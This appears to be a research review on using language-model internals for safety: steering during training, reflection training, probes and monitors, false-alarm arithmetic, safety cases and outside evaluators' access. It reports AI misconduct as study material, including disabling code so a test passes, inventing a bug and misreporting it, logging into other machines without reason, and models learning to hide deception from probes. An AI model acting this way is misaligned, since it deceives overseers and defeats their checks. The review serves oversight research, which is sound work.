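Preventative steering reduced misalignment by 96.6 per cent on average, and the selected data reduced it by 94.3 per cent. Each result comes from a single run, so the two are effectively tied. Preventative steering produced fewer incoherent answers, but it also interfered more with learning. The training data taught the model to give bad answers to legal questions, and preventative steering cut the share of these from 22.7 to 3.9 per cent, which means the method can stop a model from learning what its examples show. It did not interfere in this way on harmless tasks, and it even improved the model's answers to questions in Faroese.

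Preventative steering failed in reinforcement learning, where a model learns from rewards for its own attempts. Ordinary reinforcement learning raised a smaller model's accuracy on maths problems from 66 to 91 per cent. With the malice vector added at strength 1, accuracy stayed at 66 per cent, and at strength 5 it fell to 38. Mixing in ordinary data caused no such problem. A likely reason for the failure is that the vector changes the model's attempts, so the model practises on answers it would not give once the vector is removed. The failure is a serious limitation because developers use a lot of reinforcement learning on their strongest models.

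In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) tested whether steering a model during training has side effects like those of steering it during use. They trained three models on examples of flattery or hallucination while adding the matching vector at increasing strengths. General knowledge and coherence barely changed, but willingness to help with harmful requests did. With the hallucination vector, attack success on one benchmark fell from 61 to 22 per cent on Llama 3.1 8B and from 72 to 4 per cent on Qwen2.5-7B. Training on the hallucination examples seems to have made the models less likely to refuse harmful requests, and the vector largely prevented this.

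This side effect happened to be good, but the flattery vector gave mixed results on safety benchmarks. On Qwen2.5-14B, compliance with unsafe requests rose from 42 to 59 per cent on one benchmark, fell slightly on another and stayed the same on a third, so a developer who ran only one would have reached a conclusion that depended on which they chose.

The vectors also had surprisingly little effect on the traits they represent. At the strongest setting, the models trained on hallucination data still scored at least 70 per cent for hallucination. This may not contradict the near-elimination of misalignment in the study by Kaczér and colleagues, because they measured whether a trait spread to unrelated questions, while Tang and colleagues trained models on data that displayed the trait directly. Preventative steering may be better at keeping a trait from spreading than at stopping a model from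 learning a trait displayed in its training data.

### Counterfactual reflection training

Anthropic's researchers developed a different kind of method from their work on the Jacobian lens, which lists the words that an activation makes a model likely to say. If a model reasons with representations of things it might say, then training it to say something when asked should also change how it reasons when nobody asks. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* tests this idea with *counterfactual reflection training*, in four steps:

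1. Have Claude Haiku 4.5 start 10,000 tasks, and cut each one off at a random point.
2. Add a question such as "What's the most honest thing you can do right now?"
3. Show the model 20 principles from Anthropic's constitution, the document that describes how Claude should behave, and have it write a reflection of a few paragraphs about the task.
4. Delete the principles and train the model to write the reflection from the task and the question alone.

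In one training example, the model had disabled part of a program to stop a test from failing, and this was described as deceptive in the reflection. The training never rewards honest behaviour in the task itself, and the model is never asked to reflect in the later evaluations.

The trained model was nevertheless more honest. In one test, it took over from an agent on 27 tasks and had to write a progress report. In each task, the agent had failed to find a software bug and had secretly created one. On a scale from 0 (openly admitting this) to 1 (presenting the invented bug as real), the average score fell from 0.25 to 0.07. In 100 role-plays with instructions to deceive the user, the model's deception score fell from 0.38 to 0.05, mostly because it more often refused and told the user about the instructions.

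The researchers used the lens to check why. After training, words such as "ethical" and "honestly" ranked higher in the readouts before the model had written anything. When the researchers removed the directions for 176 such words, the dishonesty score on the bug reports returned to 0.22. Removing them from the original model changed nothing. In the role-plays, removing a similar set raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23, but also raised the original model's from 0.38 to 0.48, so part of the effect there was not due to the training.

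The experiment trained the model on text alone and used activations only for the check. It is therefore evidence that studying representations can suggest new training methods, which is a different benefit from intervening in them. It compared the trained model only with the original, so it doesn't show whether training on ordinary examples of honest reports would have worked as well.

### Whether better data would do the same job

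Google DeepMind's interpretability team is enthusiastic about using internals in training but considers "just get better data" an extremely strong alternative. It also points out that developers would have to change their standard training software to use activations, which it expects them to do only for a large benefit. The results so far support this caution. Well-chosen data matched preventative steering on emergent misalignment and kept working in reinforcement learning, and DPO beat steering once it had enough examples.

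The team replies that using a model's internals should help most where better data can't. Its main example is a model that behaves well in training and badly in real use. More examples of good behaviour may not correct such a model, because it already behaves well on them. Intervening in its representations might still push it towards a different solution. The argument is plausible, but none of the training experiments above used a model of this kind.

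A model's internal representations can also help developers improve its training data. When Claude models answered English prompts in Russian, researchers used descriptions of the models' activations to find the faulty training examples. The activations are used only to locate the problem, and the fix is ordinary data cleaning. Because this approach requires no change to the training software, developers could adopt it more easily than methods that do.

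DeepMind's team suggests testing whether researchers can change what a model learns during fine-tuning without altering the data or the loss. Success would show that intervening on the model's internals is enough to change what it learns. A developer choosing a method would still have to compare the result with what the same effort spent on data would have achieved.

### Training on an internal signal

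The other objection is that a signal may stop being informative once developers train on it. Suppose a developer has a probe for deception and adds its score to the quantity that training minimises:

loss = task loss + λ × probe score

Training can reduce the score either by making the model less deceptive or by changing how the model represents deception, so that the probe no longer detects it. The formula rewards both equally. If the second takes a smaller change to the weights, it may well happen first, and the model will still be deceptive but the developer won't be able to use the probe to detect it. Penalising a model for what it writes in its chain of thought carries the same risk.

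Merely selecting models with a probe has a milder version of this effect. Suppose that 50 of 100 trained models are deceptive, and that a probe flags 30 of those and no honest ones. If the developer discards the flagged models, the deceptive share falls from 50 to 29 per cent. But the probe can't detect any of the 20 deceptive models that remain, so running it again wouldn't help.

DeepMind's team accepts that enough training pressure will break any intervention of this kind. It is most hopeful about interventions that shift a model from one solution to another, because a modest push may make the alternative easier to learn. CAFT and preventative steering work this way. Neither rewards the model for a low probe reading, so neither directly trains it to hide a trait from the probe. A model can still learn the trait along a direction the researchers didn't remove, as the traces that survived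 CAFT suggest.

Reflection training avoids the problem more completely because its loss doesn't use activations, so the lens readings taken afterwards were independent evidence of what had changed. Circuit breakers, by contrast, train the activations directly, so a change in the activations shows only that the training met its target. Schwinn's attack succeeded on models that had met that target.

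Developers can also leave a second probe out of the model's training and use it only to check the result. This works best if the second probe reads different layers and was trained on different examples, because training that makes one probe unreliable may otherwise do the same to the other. Even then, each time developers change the training in response to the second probe's score, they are indirectly optimizing for that score too.

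## What a representation-focused safety programme would need to show

A safety programme built on representations needs an independent check for each of its claims, such as a second probe to check the effects of training. Bigger claims need more evidence. Showing that a probe raises useful alarms takes less evidence than showing that steering has made a model honest. The hardest claim to support is that a search of a model's activations has shown it to have no hidden aims.

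### Tracking a concept and using it

A probe for what a model believes may instead detect what the model thinks the user believes, as AISI points out. A decisive test would hold the model's knowledge fixed and change only the user's belief. For example, the user could say that the capital of Australia is Canberra in one version of a conversation and Sydney in another. A capable model knows the answer in both, so a probe for its own belief should give the statement "The capital of Australia is Canberra" about the same score each time. If the score drops when the user is mistaken, the probe is tracking the user's belief. Researchers should list such rival explanations, and the scores each one predicts, before they run the test, because people can explain almost any pattern of scores afterwards. If every repaired probe then fails on the next rival explanation, the concept may have no single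 signal to find.

Showing that the model uses the signal requires a different test. Sharkey and colleagues define understanding a network's decisions as being able to use knowledge of its mechanisms to predict its behaviour, even on arbitrary inputs, or to achieve some other practical goal. Most steering experiments are a weaker test, because the researchers steer first and describe the results afterwards. In a stricter version, they would use the model's internals to predict which answers to 200 new prompts will change when they remove a direction. A colleague who sees only the prompts would also predict which answers will change. The programme passes if the predictions based on internals are clearly more accurate than the colleague's and removing random directions of the same length has little effect.

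Natural language autoencoders came fairly close to passing when an edited description made Claude Opus 4.6 choose odd numbers. If researchers removed every direction they could find for a concept and the behaviour did not change, that would count against the programme.

### Equal cost

A method that works may still be a waste of money if a simpler one works as well. A probe is hard to compare fairly with a text monitor on the same compute budget because the probe needs so little computation. If the text monitor needs 10,000 times as much, the probe's budget would let it read only one conversation in 10,000, and almost any method would do better than a monitor limited to that sample.

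Suppose a developer can afford to have a text monitor read 5 per cent of conversations, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of the harmful ones it reads. If the developer picks the conversations at random, the monitor catches 4.75 per cent of all harmful conversations. If a probe picks them, and its selection includes 80 per cent of the harmful ones, the monitor catches 76 per cent. But a keyword filter or a very small language model could also pick the conversations. The probe has to outperform those, and comparing it only with random selection will overstate its value.

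In audits and investigations, methods that use internals, such as natural language autoencoders, often need more resources than text-only methods. In a fair comparison, a text-only team and a team with both kinds of tool would get the same computing time, working days and labelled examples. The text-only team could use all of these for questioning and resampling the model, while the other team would have to divide them between the two kinds of tool. If the team with both found no faults that the text-only team had missed, the work on internals would have added nothing in that setting. Guan and colleagues made a similar comparison for training and found that, given the same examples, ordinary safety training worked better than steering except when examples were scarce.

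### False alarms when misconduct is rare

A detector can do well in a test where half the cases are harmful and still be nearly useless where harm is rare. Suppose that 1 case in 10,000 is misconduct, and that a detector catches 90 per cent of it and wrongly flags 1 per cent of everything else. A million cases include 100 of misconduct. The detector catches 90 of these and also flags 9,999 harmless cases, so about 0.9 per cent of its alarms are right. In general,

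share of alarms that are right = pd / (pd + (1 − p)f)

where p is the share of cases that are misconduct, d is the share of misconduct that the detector catches, and f is its false-positive rate. When p is this small, f matters far more than d. Catching all 100 cases instead of 90 would raise the share of correct alarms only to 1.0 per cent. The table shows the effect of lowering f, for a million cases.

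| False-positive rate | Correct alarms | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 9,999 | 0.9% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 1,000 | 8% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.001% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

The acceptable false-alarm rate depends on what happens after an alarm. If a reviewer spends five minutes on each alarm, reviewers using the detector with a 1 per cent rate need about 840 hours to find 90 real cases, or more than nine hours per case. That is a small effort for catching an attempt to sabotage safety research, but far too much for catching a rude reply. If an alarm cuts off a user's access, even the 0.01 per cent rate is too high, because more than half of the people affected have done nothing wrong.

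A second detector can remove many of the false alarms. Suppose the first detector raises about 90 correct alarms and 10,000 false ones, and a text monitor then confirms 90 per cent of the correct alarms and clears 99 per cent of the false ones. About 81 correct and 100 false alarms remain, so 45 per cent are correct. However, the harmless cases that triggered the first detector may be likely to trigger any monitor. If the text monitor clears only 90 per cent of them, about 7 per cent of the remaining alarms are correct.

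To be 95 per cent confident that a detector's false-positive rate is below 0.01 per cent, a developer would need to test it on about 30,000 harmless cases from the setting where it will be used and get no false alarms. Guan and colleagues set their thresholds using 51 safe replies. The published rates are also much higher than 0.01 per cent. For example, the rolling attention probe for Gemini flagged 0.7 per cent of ordinary short prompts.

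It would count against a detector if it missed most of the misconduct at any tolerable false-positive rate. The probe in *AgentDecept* showed signs of this, losing two thirds of its detections when the researchers halved its false-positive rate.

### Natural faults, new settings and later models

Researchers have tested most detectors on misconduct that they staged or trained into a model. A better test would use misconduct that arose on its own, and OpenAI has tried a promising design for this. To evaluate a new monitoring system, it recreated a few situations from internal use in which a model had misbehaved, and reran them with the new safeguards. The new safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions than before, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity. In one missed case, a model looking for a missing resource had logged in to other live machines without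 a good reason.

To test a probe, a developer could fix its weights and threshold, then replay incidents in the same way. Running a text monitor on the same incidents would show what the probe adds, and ordinary runs of the same tasks would show how often each gives a false alarm. However, the test would cover only incidents that somebody noticed, usually from what the model wrote or did. The most informative cases would be those that a text monitor missed but other evidence later exposed, such as a backup of a file that the model had secretly changed. These are probably so rare that companies would have to pool them.

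If detectors did much worse on natural faults than on planted ones, most of the published success rates would mean little. The evidence so far is mixed. Investigators found planted quirks far less often in some of the less artificial model organisms, but natural language autoencoders helped explain the Russian replies to English prompts, a fault nobody had planted.

A probe that works in one setting can fail in another. A linear probe for Gemini caught most short attacks but almost no long ones. The researchers knew to test long attacks because Gemini accepts very long prompts. But designers tend to test the changes they have already thought of, so someone else should choose some of the test settings.

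Later models may bring problems that tests on current ones don't reveal. AISI notes that future systems may use concepts that people find alien, or may reason in their activations without writing anything down. Researchers often interpret a feature by highlighting the words on which it is active, and it isn't clear how they would do this for reasoning without words. AISI suggests trying the tools on systems that already outperform people in a narrow field, such as chess programs. It also asks whether there is a universal lying mechanism that even a very capable model would have to use to deceive people. A detector for this mechanism might carry over from one model to the next, but nobody has shown that the mechanism exists.

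A probe fits only one model, so the method for making it has to carry over to new models. Researchers could write down how they choose the layer, the examples and the threshold, then follow the same instructions on the next model before they know anything about its faults. If they have to adjust the method for each new model until it detects known faults, they have no good reason to expect it to detect unknown ones.

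### Side effects and pressure

Changing one behaviour can damage others, so a programme would also need to show that its interventions have acceptable side effects. AISI concludes that nobody has yet shown any method of intervening in a model's activations to be a reliable, central technique. *Automated Interpretability-Driven Model Auditing and Control* (Barez, 2026) proposes a system that would predict a correction's side effects and verify its outcome. A test could follow the same order, with researchers first listing the side effects they expect and the largest they would accept, then making the change and running a broad set of evaluations, including some that seem unrelated to it.

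A large, unpredicted side effect would be more worrying than a moderate, predicted one, because it would show that the researchers didn't know what they were changing. The limits should also take account of the side effects of the alternative. Flow-based steering damaged the general knowledge of Guan and colleagues' smallest model, but ordinary safety training also made that model refuse safe requests more often. For evaluations, AISI suggests that testers could avoid disturbing the model by rewriting a prompt until the representation of being tested becomes less active, instead of suppressing it by steering.

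Attackers can put pressure on a signal, and so can training that happens to reward a model for evading a detector. AISI distinguishes deliberately training against a lie detector from accidentally leaking its judgements into training. For example, a developer who discards every transcript that a probe has flagged never trains on the probe's score, but does train on the transcripts that got past it.

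A good test would train several copies of a model under increasing pressure to lower a probe's score, and measure their misconduct by some other means. It would be worrying if the score fell but misconduct didn't. A single failure under extreme pressure wouldn't rule out using the probe, since probably no detector would keep working under those conditions. The developer needs to know how much pressure the probe can withstand, and whether that is more than ordinary training applies.

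Researchers face a similar pressure when they choose methods by benchmark results. *Balancing Rigor and Utility*, a review of Google DeepMind's pragmatic programme, warns of Goodhart's law, under which a measure becomes less reliable the harder people optimise for it. An outside body could keep part of each benchmark secret and use every case only once.

### What a clean result rules out

Even detectors that pass these tests would give limited assurance when they find nothing. Suppose a model completes 300 independent trials without misbehaving. The highest failure rate still consistent with this, at the usual 95 per cent confidence, is

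limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

where n is the number of trials. For 300 trials it is about 1 per cent. A model with that failure rate would fail 10,000 times in a million tasks. Getting the limit down to 1 in 10,000 would take about 30,000 clean trials.

The formula assumes that every failure in a trial would be noticed by the testers. If they detect only a share c of the failures, the limit becomes

limit = (1 − 0.05^(1/n)) / c

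When 300 trials reveal no failures, the 95 per cent upper limit on the failure rate is about 2 per cent if the testers detect half of the failures and about 10 per cent if they detect a tenth. The share they detect is the method's coverage, and if that is unknown, the clean trials set no useful limit.

The trials also have to be independent. If the testers ran each of 30 scenarios ten times, and a model that behaves well once in a scenario always behaves well in that scenario, they have only 30 independent trials and the limit is 9.5 per cent. The limit also applies only to the conditions sampled. If a model misbehaves only when it handles money, or only after a certain date, testers would learn almost nothing about that from 300 coding tasks completed without misbehaviour.

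Planting known faults and counting how many an auditor finds gives one estimate of coverage, but natural faults may be harder to find. Another estimate uses the overlap between what two methods find, as ecologists do when they mark and recapture animals. Suppose one method finds 20 faults, another finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. The second method found half of the first method's faults, so it probably found about half of all the faults, which puts the total at about 30. The two methods together found 25, so about five remain. This estimate is too low if both methods find the same easy faults, and it leaves out any fault that neither can detect.

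### Internals in a safety case

A safety case brings such results together in one argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) lists four components: scope, objectives, arguments and evidence. If a developer uses a probe to monitor coding agents, the scope might be one company's internal use, and the objective might be to stop sabotage before it reaches a product. The argument would be that monitoring catches sabotage in time, and the probe's test results would be part of the evidence. Stating the scope makes it harder to rely on those results elsewhere, such as in a public product.

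Developers have only begun to write such arguments. In September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. OpenAI treats full safety cases as an "aspirational north star" and says they are hard to make as rigorous as those in aviation or nuclear power because each new level of AI capability brings emergent complexity.

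Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) gives a more concrete idea of where internals could fit. The third of the eight main claims in its argument about misalignment is that severe, undetected misalignment affecting a model's behaviour everywhere is "very unlikely". Four lines of evidence support this claim: experience with earlier models, experience with deliberately adversarial training, the details of how the current models were trained, and the alignment assessment. Anthropic concludes only that such misalignment is "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely" when it considers each line alone. The stronger conclusion therefore needs the four lines to be at least partly independent, and findings from activations would strengthen it most if they could expose a fault that the other evidence would miss.

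Evidence from internals could also support the argument where Anthropic says it is weak. The company lists as a limitation that evaluation awareness may be more common than it believes. A validated measure of awareness would help to show how far the behavioural tests can be trusted. Another claim in the argument is that safeguards are likely to prevent a catastrophe from misalignment that is known or appears only in certain contexts, and a probe could be one of those safeguards. In all these places, the developer would still have an argument without the evidence from internals, though a weaker one.

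*Safety Cases*, an online guide, describes an "understanding safety case", in which researchers would analyse the finished model well enough to certify that it produces only safe outputs. The argument would rest mainly on the model's internals. According to the guide, progress in interpretability could eventually make this possible. It would require the nearly complete understanding that Amodei hopes for and Nanda doubts is within reach.

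The guide also describes cases that rely on preventing harm, with monitoring and control evaluations as evidence. A control evaluation tests whether the safeguards would hold against a misaligned model, as ordinary red-teaming tests them against a malicious user. A probe suits this kind of case much better, because the red team can measure how often the whole set of safeguards fails with and without the probe, even if nobody fully understands what it detects.

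### Who can repeat the experiments

A developer that writes its own safety case chooses which results to put in it, so outsiders need to be able to check those results. Results about internals are unusually hard to check because computing activations requires the model's weights. Outsiders can repeat an experiment on an open model, but if it fails, they can't tell whether the original result was wrong or the two models differ. Researchers had this problem when they tried some of the Jacobian lens experiments on Qwen, with mixed success.

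A proper replication would follow the written procedure on the original model, with new prompts and without help from the original team. If the effect disappeared, or became no larger than the effect of random directions, that would count against the programme.

Outside reviewers have often had to work from documents. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, used only Anthropic's own report. Anthropic could have vetoed their review but required no redactions. A review like this can find gaps in an argument but not mistakes in the measurements behind it. In early 2026, however, four companies gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw chains of thought, according to METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026).

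Access widened further in the autumn. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced "employee-like access" for a METR team. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that the team works in Anthropic's offices on company equipment. In November, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four assessors. Mowshowitz's blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026) quotes the terms for three of them. The fourth, Transluce, published its terms in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

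| Evaluator | Stated access | Can it examine activations? |
|---|---|---|
| METR, at Anthropic | Employee-like access, including internal tools | Unconfirmed |
| Goodfire, at OpenAI | Model internals, using Goodfire's own platform | Yes |
| Apollo Research, at OpenAI | Selected models and training checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems | Unclear |
| METR, at OpenAI | Samples from checkpoints of one large training run, transcripts, monitoring records | Unclear |
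| Transluce, at OpenAI | A handful of models with raw chains of thought, internal evaluations, transcripts | Not part of the stated terms |

Goodfire, an interpretability company, is therefore the only evaluator that clearly can. It isn't an ideal replicator, because its main audience is OpenAI's researchers, although it will also publish findings. Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks a lot like contract work. *OpenAI Explored $5 Billion–Plus Acquisition of Startup That Decodes How AI ‘Thinks’*, in The Information, reports that Anthropic backs Goodfire and that OpenAI considered buying it. A second team without such ties to leading developers should repeat Goodfire's important results, though the ties don't make those results wrong.

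How much METR and Apollo Research can learn from access to a checkpoint depends on whether they can run the weights and record the activations, or can only request text from the model. Apollo Research studies scheming by AI models, and its *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four subjects, including whether reasoning relevant to subversion would be detectable. Text alone can't settle that for reasoning that a model doesn't write down. Apollo Research's earlier post, *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), gives evaluation awareness as one of three reasons why testing a finished model isn't enough.

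Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, can ask for more access during its six weeks at OpenAI, and it will report publicly what it asked for and what OpenAI refused. If it asks for activations, the public will learn whether OpenAI refused. But it can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, which may include the most capable ones.

Access also doesn't guarantee that the public can check a finding. METR could freely share the main conclusions about risk from its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. The company said it wanted to remove confidential information that could help other AI developers move faster. That assessment was about the speed of AI research, but a company might treat details of its models' internals the same way. Readers would then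 know that an outsider had confirmed a result, but they couldn't judge how the outsider had confirmed it.

Replicators also need to talk to the original researchers. Results can depend on the choice of layer, examples and steering strength, and often only the researchers know which other choices they tried and dropped. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of OpenAI's assessors seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none can read the company's internal messages (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors. According to EconoTimes, Irene Solaiman, policy chief at Hugging Face, says evaluators also need expertise and repeatable tests.

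### One safeguard among several

Few methods would pass all these tests today, but developers already have models to protect. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* describes an approach it calls "defense in depth", which combines sandboxes, alignment tests, monitoring and measures against misuse so that one safeguard can stop what another lets through. Even a mediocre probe is useful here if it catches some of what the other safeguards miss. Developers also rely on models' written reasoning, although they know it can be incomplete, so it would be inconsistent to require near-certainty from methods that read activations.

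The main argument against a lower standard is that safeguards can fail together. Suppose there are three, and each misses 10 per cent of harmful actions. If their failures are independent, one harmful action in 1,000 gets past all three. But if half of each safeguard's misses come from a shared cause, such as a kind of deception absent from all the training examples, about 5 per cent get past all three, which is 50 times as many. Developers who test each safeguard alone would not see the difference. A capable model trying to avoid detection could make the problem worse by looking for actions that none of the safeguards covers.

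A weak safeguard can also do harm by making people careless. A company with a probe may decide it can relax a sandbox or read fewer transcripts. If the people responsible for each safeguard accept a low standard because other safeguards exist, none of the safeguards has to be reliable.

A reasonable compromise is to let developers add a probe to their other safeguards on modest evidence, but to credit it in the safety case only for the share of harmful actions it caught in tests after the other safeguards had missed them. A developer who can handle the false alarms loses little by running an unproven probe this way. If the probe replaces another safeguard, it should have to meet the full standard. That includes a probe that decides which conversations a text monitor will read, because nothing else examines the conversations it clears.
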